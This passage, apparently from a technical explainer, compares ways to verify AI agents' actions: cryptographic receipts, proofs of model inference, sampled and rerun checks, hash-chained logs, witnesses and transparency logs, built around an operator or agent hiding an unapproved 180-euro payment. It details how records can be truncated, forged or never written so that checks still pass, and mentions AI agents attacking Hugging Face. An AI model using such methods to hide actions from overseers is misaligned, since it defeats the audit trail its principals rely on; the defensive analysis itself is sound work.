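A MAC receipt should take even less time, because HMAC needs only two rounds of hashing. The 12 milliseconds that Basu reports for NabaOS include comparing the model's claims with the receipts, and computing the tag probably takes very little of that time. Computing time is a poor reason to prefer MAC receipts, since a receipt that anyone can check takes less than a millisecond.

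### Proofs of a model's run

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) reran zkLLM, a 2024 proof system, on a gaming graphics card. The table compares their result with newer systems and a Sello receipt. Most of the FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security, but the time for a single request comes from *Maverick* (2026), a paper about a rival method, not the Llama model of the same name.

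| Evidence | Model and length of text | Machine that produces it | Time to produce | Time to check | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sello receipt | No model, one call to a service | Apple M2 laptop | 0.45 ms | 0.28 ms | 467 bytes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One RTX 3090 | 388.3 s | 2.36 s | 183 kB |
| zkAgent | GPT-2, 512 tokens | – | About 205 s | 0.42 s | – |
| zkAgent | A coding assistant's run | – | 99.74 s | 0.28 s | – |
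| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 19 s | 134.8 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | One H100 | About 9 s in a batch, 58.8 s alone | 17 to 21 s | 18.8 MB |

The rows cover different models and guarantees, so they can't be ranked against each other. The zkAgent figures come from the abstract by Wang and colleagues, which doesn't specify the machine or the proof size. It gives 0.40 seconds per token for GPT-2, which works out to about 205 seconds for the whole text. GPT-2 is hundreds of times smaller than Qwen2.5-32B. Sable's proof covers every token the model wrote but isn't zero-knowledge. FlashProve's proof hides the weights but checks only one token by default. The receipt in the first row doesn't prove anything about a model.

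The two times for FlashProve differ because of batching. Its prover handles about 110 tokens per second, but according to Solberg it does so in batches of 24 requests. A full batch takes nearly four minutes, or about 9 seconds per request. Batching can lower costs for a provider with many customers, but each customer probably waits longer for a proof.

A fairer comparison might be how much more computing a proof takes than running the model normally. Solberg reports that a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. For FlashProve, Help Net Security reports about 72 times per GPU, and 94 times at the heaviest load. But Solberg's baseline is his own software for the integer model, while Anthropic's is vLLM, a widely used program built for speed. If Solberg's software is slower than vLLM, his ratio makes Sable look better than it is.

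Generating proofs has become much faster in a short time. Infobae, citing Anthropic's report, says that VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same Llama model. The company Attestable claims to prove 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model but hasn't published its code.

Proof sizes haven't improved in the same way. The zkLLM proof is over 700 times smaller than Sable's, because zkLLM uses a type of commitment that gives short proofs but requires arithmetic with much larger numbers. A Sable proof takes about 23 seconds to download at 50 Mbit/s, longer than it takes to check. Solberg has reduced the proof from 360 MiB and plans to add a much smaller second proof that the first is valid.

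"One GPU" also understates the hardware needed. A Sable run of 16,384 tokens involves about 600 billion intermediate numbers, or 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each, so the prover works through the model layer by layer and computes many values twice instead of storing them. It still needs up to 188 GB of ordinary memory, and FlashProve needs about 290 GB. The 16,384-token run takes 398 seconds, slightly more than four times as long as a 4,096-token run, because the work in the attention step grows with the square of the text's length.

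FlashProve's provider also spends about 39 minutes preparing the commitment to the weights, but this adds almost no time per request because one commitment can be used for millions of requests.

Providers often store a model's weights with fewer bits to make it run faster, but Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) found in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* that fewer bits don't reduce proving time in proportion. A proof system calculates modulo a large prime, so a four-bit number may take as much work as an eight-bit one. Choosing a suitable integer format still matters a great deal, because proving ordinary floating-point arithmetic could take more than 1,200 times as long, by their estimate.

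Song, who claims to prove floating-point runs directly, reports 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of the size of Sable's. His abstract also reports 1.49 seconds for a model with 30 billion parameters, but that figure isn't comparable with the times in the table because it covers only one part of the proof, in a setup that makes some of the weights public.

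### Basu's "minutes per query"

Basu's main practical objection to proofs is that they are slow. His table comparing them with receipts lists a "verification overhead" of minutes per query for proofs and under 15 milliseconds per response for NabaOS. His abstract more accurately describes the minutes as proving time. Wang and colleagues report that zkAgent takes between one and a half and three and a half minutes to make a proof, but less than half a second to check it.

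Basu may mean everything that verification adds to a query, which would make the table defensible, but most readers would take him to mean the checker's time. His figure is also hard to trace because his reference for zkAgent gives the wrong authors, title and paper number.

Checking did once take that long. zkGPT, the earlier system that Wang and colleagues compare theirs with, took 4,361 seconds (about 73 minutes) to check a 512-token text. For large models, Sable and FlashProve both still need around 20 seconds. Basu's claim about hardware needs a similar correction, because the provider does need an expensive GPU to make a proof, but these checks run on an ordinary processor.

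*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) repeats a calculation that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens, plus 23 days for commitments. This estimate is also too pessimistic now, because it multiplies the time for one pass through the model by 2,000. Systems such as zkAgent and Sable prove the whole text in one pass, and a provider can reuse a commitment to the weights.

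Basu's conclusion still holds for the agents he has in mind, which should answer in under a second, because no system in the table comes close to proving a model's run that quickly. But the company with the invoice could tell the bank to hold the payment until the proof has arrived and passed. With Sable, that would take a little over two minutes, an insignificant delay for an invoice due in two weeks.

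Waiting for proofs adds more delay if the agent has to stop many times. An agent that pays ten invoices in one conversation and waits for a proof before each payment needs ten proofs instead of one at the end. Each proof covers a longer text than the last unless the proof system can build on the previous proof.

### A thousand requests a day

Suppose the company's agent sends 1,000 requests a day to Qwen2.5-32B. Each request uses 4,096 tokens in total and leads to one call to a service that issues Sello receipts. Solberg estimates that one proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices.

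| Daily cost | Sable proofs | Sello receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Producing | About 26 GPU-hours, or $64 | 0.45 seconds of processor time |
| Checking | About 5.3 hours on one processor core | 0.28 seconds |
| Storing | 132 GiB | Just under half a megabyte |

Proving a day's requests separately would take a single GPU more than 24 hours, so it would fall further behind every day. Sable can prove four requests together in 253 seconds, which would cut the day's work to about 18 hours, at a cost of $44. Solberg's privacy objection to joint proofs doesn't apply here, because all the requests belong to the same company.

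By Solberg's ratio, the GPU time for running the model normally would cost between $1.30 and $1.60 a day, so proofs raise the bill from trivial to noticeable. At 6.4 cents per request, the cost is very little for a payment of 240 euros but a lot for a question about the weather. Storing a year's worth of proofs would take about 47 TiB.

Receipts take much less computation than proofs partly because they establish something different. A company that suspects its operator of substituting models needs the proof, because receipts don't show which model ran. The proof doesn't show whether a supplier was paid, so a company checking that needs receipts.

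### Proving later, or only a sample

Because Sable's runs are exactly repeatable, the provider can store the prompt, seed and reply, and make the proof months later if somebody asks for one. On most days it would make no proofs, so it would pay almost nothing. But it would still have to serve the integer model to everyone from the start.

The company also needs a record of what the provider originally sent. Otherwise, the provider could run the committed model after a complaint, prove that output and claim it was the original reply. Signing the original prompt, seed and reply prevents this and takes less than a millisecond. The provider could still refuse to make the proof or go out of business first, so the contract should treat a missing proof as a failed one.

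Proving after the fact removes the wait, but each proof takes as much computing as before. To reduce the total, the company can ask for proofs of a random sample, chosen after the provider has sent and signed all its replies. If the provider used a cheaper model for a share f of the requests, and the company picks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

With f = 0.05 and k = 50, the chance of detection is 92 percent. Fifty proofs cost $3.20 and take 1.3 GPU-hours, so a company can detect regular substitution for a twentieth of the price of proving everything.

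Sampling is much less likely to catch a single fraud. If the operator changed one payment request out of 1,000, a sample of 50 would include it only 5 percent of the time. To reduce this risk, the company can ask for a proof for every payment above, say, 200 euros and sample the rest. An operator who knows the threshold may keep its frauds below it, but that limits how much it can steal with each one.

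### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Anchuri and colleagues apply sampling inside a single run of the model. A language model consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron's value depends on the values in the layer before. The provider commits to all these values with Merkle trees. The checker then picks a random path from the output back to the input, one neuron per layer. The provider reveals the values and weights needed to recompute each neuron on the path, and the checker compares the recomputed values with the committed ones.

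For Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same machine. The evidence was about 3.4 MB and took 12 milliseconds to check. This is much faster than any of the full proofs and would be fast enough for an interactive agent.

The method relies on an observation about neural networks rather than a mathematical guarantee. If two models behave differently, their internal values should differ in many places, so a random path should reveal the substitution. In a test comparing the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base model, the values differed measurably in every layer. This is encouraging because the two models have very similar weights, but the test used only 25 texts.

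A dishonest provider could also run the right model but make a small change to the computation. If it alters one neuron in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through that neuron. To have a 50% chance of catching the change, the checker would need about 2,800 paths, which would take nearly 10 GB of evidence if they had no data in common. A small change may be enough to alter what an agent does, since the provider can raise the score of "2400" above that of "240" by changing a single number in the final layer. The checker could start every path from the token the model chose, but the provider could then hide the change one layer earlier.

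Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging the internal values, including one that swapped the most and least likely tokens. All of the forgeries left detectable differences, but the researchers stress that stronger attacks may exist. It is still an open problem whether the method can stop a provider that is free to forge anything.

The method also limits who can check. The checker has to choose the path after the provider has committed, so a third party can't be sure the choice was random. The Fiat–Shamir method, which solves this for full proofs, would be unsafe here because a cheating provider could try slightly different commitments on its own machine until the hash selected a path that didn't expose the cheating. If one attempt in ten escapes detection, the provider needs about ten attempts. These checks also aren't zero-knowledge, since each one reveals some of the weights.

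They also describe a version with two providers, at least one of them honest. If the providers' answers differ, the checker repeatedly halves the range of steps to find the first one where their calculations disagree, then recomputes that step. For a billion steps, the search takes about 30 rounds. The company would have to pay for every request twice, and both providers would need exactly reproducible arithmetic.

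### Rerunning the model

Karvonen and colleagues' method, DiFR, requires no extra computation from the provider. The checker reruns the model with its own trusted software and compares the outputs. Rounding differences and the random choice of tokens would normally make this comparison unreliable, but the provider and the checker use the same random seed, which removes most of the variation.

Many programs choose a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and picking the candidate with the highest total. Suppose the model gives "240" a score of 8.0 and "420" a score of 7.2, and the seed produces noise of 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 8.3 and 8.1, so the token should be "240". If the provider's reply contains "420" instead, the checker records the gap of 0.2. An honest provider sometimes produces small gaps because of rounding, but over 98 percent of its tokens match exactly. A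 provider using a different model or different settings produces more and larger gaps, so the checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold.

DiFR needed about 300 tokens of output to reliably detect that a provider had compressed the model's weights to four bits. A randomly chosen batch from the compressed model scored worse than a randomly chosen honest batch more than 99.9 percent of the time. When the provider and checker used different types of GPU, detecting some changes took thousands of tokens, and one small change to the randomness setting remained hard to distinguish from honest variation.

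The checker can process the finished text all at once, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating it. Checking therefore takes less work than generating the original reply, while a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as much work as running the model. The checker can also do this long after the reply was generated, and anyone can try it today on open models by asking for replies generated without randomness.

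But the checker needs the weights and hardware that can run the model. For a closed model, only the provider or an auditor it trusts with the weights can run the check, so the company has to trust their result. DiFR's result is also statistical and covers a batch of text, which works well for detecting a systematic substitution or a bug. A single altered amount could be lost in the average, although Karvonen and colleagues describe variants that count rare, large gaps more heavily.

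In a faster version, the provider sends compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values. This detects four-bit compression of the model from two tokens, but it doesn't check how the provider chose those tokens. A provider could write "pay 2400 euros" by hand, run the right model over that text and send valid fingerprints. The faster version is therefore a poor test of what an agent decided, although it is a good test of which model is running.

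*Maverick* moves the extra work to the client. In a simple check of this kind, the client, or someone it trusts, picks a secret random vector before the client sends any requests and multiplies it by each of the model's weight matrices. For example, if a matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the secret vector is (5, 1), the client stores their product, (8, 14). Later, the server returns (4, 10) as the product of the matrix and (2, 1). The client computes 5 · 4 + 1 · 10 = 30 from the server's answer and 8 · 2 + 14 · 1 = 30 from its stored values, and the results match. If the server had returned (4, 11), the first result would have been 31 and the check would have failed.

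For Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 GB, the client stores only 3.3 GB of data, and the server does nothing beyond running the model. The server must not learn the secret vector, because it could then give a wrong answer, such as (3, 15), that also yields 30. The client could also make up a matching record, so the check, like a MAC receipt, can convince only the party that holds the secret.

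## How would anyone know that an action is missing from the record?

Suppose the agent pays the supplier 240 euros and then sends 180 euros to an account nobody approved. The operator gives the company a receipt for the first payment and doesn't mention the second. The receipt passes every check, because the checks test only the evidence the company receives.

### Why stronger evidence doesn't help

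*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this problem would remain even with stronger cryptography. The company receives the same evidence whether the agent made only the 240-euro payment or also sent the 180 euros and the operator left no record of it. Any method of checking that evidence must therefore give the same answer in both cases. If the answer is "nothing is missing", it is wrong in the second case.

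Zhao's result covers signatures, hash chains and outside copies of a log's latest hash. It also applies to MAC receipts, and the same reasoning extends to zero-knowledge proofs. A proof that the model wrote the 240-euro request covers only one prompt and one output. A proof of the agent's whole program can show that one run requested exactly one payment, but the operator can run the program again without making a proof. A proof that a payment stayed under the 500-euro limit gives no information about payments that have no proof.

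A claim of completeness is much easier to disprove than to support. A single authentic receipt for 180 euros paid to someone else refutes "the agent paid only the supplier", however many other records are missing. To support the claim, the company needs a record outside the operator's control in which any other payment would have left a trace.

Records can also have gaps without any fraud. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left some of the model's tool calls out of its saved records in 19 of 28 runs. When the model requested several calls at once, the software rejected them, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the rejected calls nor the rejection. The rejected calls never ran, so these gaps did no harm, but the records looked complete.

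Careful reading doesn't reveal such gaps either. Dai and colleagues asked two language models whether records from another coding agent were faithful. In some of the records, the software had left out one of the agent's replies. One model called 7 of 14 such records unfaithful, along with 5 of 13 honest ones. The other called 8 of 14 unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest ones, so neither could tell the difference.

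After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an analysis of "the full attacker action log", which had more than 17,000 events. The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions. But according to that timeline, investigators could retrieve only some of the agents' logs.

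### A chain of five entries

Brian Kuan's halo-record, an open-source package, keeps an agent's actions in a hash chain, so each entry contains the hash of the one before it. The two payments could produce these entries, with hashes h₁ to h₅:

1. Opened the invoice
2. Sent 240 euros to the supplier
3. Bank accepted 240 euros
4. Sent 180 euros to another account
5. Reported "I paid 240 euros"

A checker recomputes every hash and compares each entry's copy of the previous entry's hash with the recomputed one. The operator could try to hide the second payment in several ways.

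| What the operator does | What the checker finds |
|---|---|
| Changes 180 to 18 in entry 4 | Entry 4 no longer matches h₄ |
| Removes entry 4 | Entry 5 contains h₄, but the entry before it has the hash h₃ |
| Removes entries 4 and 5 | Nothing wrong |
| Never writes entry 4 | Nothing wrong |
| Removes entry 4, puts h₃ into entry 5 and recomputes its hash | Nothing wrong |

Entries can be cut off the end of a chain without detection because the first three entries of a valid chain also form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a similar log for software that designs DNA, notes that nobody can tell a shortened chain from one that was always short.

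Anyone who can write to the file can rebuild the chain, because computing the hashes requires no key. Adding a secret key to the hashes would stop an intruder who didn't have the key, but not the operator, who would have it.

Dai and colleagues tested a chain against software that writes false entries from the start. They added one to the coding agent aider, then made aider write entries that left out a model reply in 14 runs and included an invented sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

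### An outside witness

Halo-record's documentation acknowledges that an operator who holds the chain can "delete the bad day and re-seal the chain", or never write an entry at all. As a remedy, it proposes a witness, a party outside the operator's control that regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash.

Suppose the witness stores "5, h₅" on Monday evening. By Friday the chain has 40 entries. The operator then removes entry 4 and rebuilds everything after it. The checker recomputes the chain and finds that the fifth hash is no longer h₅. The witness doesn't need to see the entries' contents.

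But if the operator removes entry 4 before Monday evening, or never writes it, the witness stores the count and hash of a four-entry chain, and every later check passes. The package calls this check's result a "completeness verdict", and Help Net Security's *Halo-record* also presents the witness as the way to close the gap. Both claims are too strong, because a witness can show only that the entries it had already covered were not later removed or changed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a similar system that uses a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

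A witness is still useful, because an operator often doesn't know when it records an entry that the entry will later be embarrassing. The more often the witness stores a new hash, the less time the operator has to remove an entry before a stored hash covers it.

The company also needs a reason to trust the witness. A witness run by the operator proves nothing to the company. Kuan told Help Net Security that he plans to fund the project with a hosted witness service. If agent vendors pay for that service, it will have the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the firm it audits.

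### How a public log shows that it has only grown

A transparency log applies the same idea to entries from many parties. Its operator regularly publishes a checkpoint, a signed statement of the log's Merkle root and, usually, its size. An inclusion proof, the short list of hashes described at the start, shows that a given receipt is under that root. A consistency proof shows that a newer root covers all the old entries, unchanged and in the same order.

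Suppose the log has four entries and the root R₄. Then it adds two more, with hashes l₅ and l₆. The new root is

R₆ = H(R₄ ‖ H(l₅ ‖ l₆)).

The log's operator sends the company H(l₅ ‖ l₆). The company, which saved R₄, appends this value to R₄, hashes the result and compares it with R₆. If someone had removed the second entry, the first four would give a different root, and nobody could feasibly find a value that gives R₆ when hashed with R₄. For logs of other sizes, the proof may need a few more hashes.

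The log's operator could also keep two trees, one with the 180-euro receipt to show the bank and one without it to show the company. Each tree would grow consistently, so neither side would notice.

Cosigning witnesses prevent this. Each witness remembers the last checkpoint it signed, and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. An Internet-Draft on the IETF's website also has witnesses publish their signatures outside the log operator's control. Suppose the bank and the company both require signatures from three of the same five witnesses. At least one witness would then have to sign both of two conflicting trees, and an honest witness would refuse to sign the second.

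### Did the log return every receipt?

In Sello, the company searches the public log for receipts that carry the hash of its agent's token. Figuera separates checking each receipt that the search returns from knowing that it returned all of them. If the log holds twenty matching receipts and its operator returns ten, all ten pass. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen, because the search index may be incomplete or the company may be searching the wrong log. Figuera lists three remedies:

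- The log's operator signs a statement that its answer includes every matching receipt among the first N entries. It can still lie, but if a missing receipt turns up later, the company can use an inclusion proof to show that the statement was false.
- The company downloads the whole log and searches it on its own computer. It can recompute the root from the entries and compare it with the witnesses' checkpoint, which would reveal any missing entry. A million Sello receipts take up about half a gigabyte, so this is practical for a small log but not for a very large one.
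- The bank sends each receipt to several independent logs, and the company searches all of them. One dishonest log then can't hide a receipt without the others' help.

The current version of Sello includes none of these.

Numbering the receipts would also help. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating failures of AI agents, has recorders number the entries on each channel they watch. If the bank numbered its receipts for each token and the company found receipts 1 and 3, the company would know that 2 was missing. It would not notice a missing receipt 4 until receipt 5 arrived.

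All of this assumes that the bank issued a receipt. If the agent pays through a bank that doesn't take part, or acts without calling any service, the log has no record of the action. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and considers it Sello's most fundamental limitation.

He suggests that chosen services could send "heartbeat" receipts every few seconds, whether or not the agent calls them. A gap would suggest that someone was blocking receipts. The operator could block the heartbeats too, so he would have the services also send some directly to the owner. A heartbeat that included the latest receipt number would reveal a missing last receipt. But regular heartbeats from one bank would not help the company detect a payment through another.

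### Comparing two records

Zhao proposes comparing the agent's log with a record that neither the agent nor its operator writes. For payments, this can be the bank statement. The comparison has to go both ways, because a payment that appears only on the statement is missing from the log, and one that appears only in the log may never have happened.

Payments also change a balance. If the account held 5,000 euros in the morning and 4,580 in the evening, and the only receipt is for 240, the company knows that 180 euros are unaccounted for.

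In an example that Zhao constructed, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same email account. Zhao leaves open who sent it. For bank transactions, the company can avoid this doubt by giving the agent its own login.

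A gap in the second record can mislead as well. In another of Zhao's scenarios, the log that should hold a person's approval of an email disappears when the firm moves its data. Zhao doesn't count the email as a violation, since the person may well have approved it.

Dai and colleagues measured how well such comparisons work for the software that runs an agent. Their test environment kept its own ledger of what passed between that software and the model. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the ledger with the agent's record caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. On other records they had set aside for testing, it caught 109 of 115 alterations.

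In the first of these tests, the model provider's stored copy of every call also matched the ledger exactly. A provider that the operator doesn't control could therefore supply the second record, if it keeps its copies and is willing to share them. That record would show what the model requested, but not what the operator did without the model. If the operator hosts the model or keeps the ledger, the company must again rely on the operator's word. In all sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited, the software that runs the agent is the only writer of the record.

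### No evidence, no payment

The bank could also refuse any payment request that comes without an inclusion proof showing that the operator entered the request in a public log. The agent would then be unable to pay through that bank without leaving an entry. Similarly, the smart contract in ERC-8354 checks a permission and releases the money in one transaction.

Other systems apply such a condition to the agent's tool calls in general. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a call runs only after a checking program has accepted a proof about that exact tool and input, and each approved request can run at most once. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the infrastructure writes an evidence record to an append-only store before it executes an action. The paper concludes that every executed action has evidence. That is true of actions that pass through this infrastructure, but an operator who controls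 it may be able to send a payment another way. The condition is much stronger when the bank enforces it, because the operator can't change the bank's software.

Like Farley's "allow" receipts, an entry made before the payment can't show that the money moved. The signed receipts in *CATP* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' actions, have the same limit because each covers only one entry, made before the action. The bank therefore still has to issue a receipt for the result. If that receipt is missing, the company will at least see a request without a result and can ask the bank about it.

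The condition also makes payments slower and less reliable, because the bank has to wait for the log entry and nobody can pay while the log is down.

Several channels would remain uncovered:

- Other services may accept ordinary requests. An agent with access to a second bank can simply use that one.
- The agent can act on the operator's own machines, for example by changing a file. In *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, a separate signer decides on each tool call, but the results of calls that the agent runs itself enter the log only as the agent's own report.
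- One permitted call can have many effects. A request to run a script may produce a single entry even if the script sends fifty emails.

HANSARD puts its recorders at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and the delegation of tasks. It acknowledges that anything outside these channels is not recorded.

The company can narrow the gap by giving the agent as few logins as possible and asking each service to refuse calls that come without evidence. This doesn't protect data that the operator already has. The operator can copy the supplier list to another machine without a login from the company, and no outside service has any reason to record the copy.
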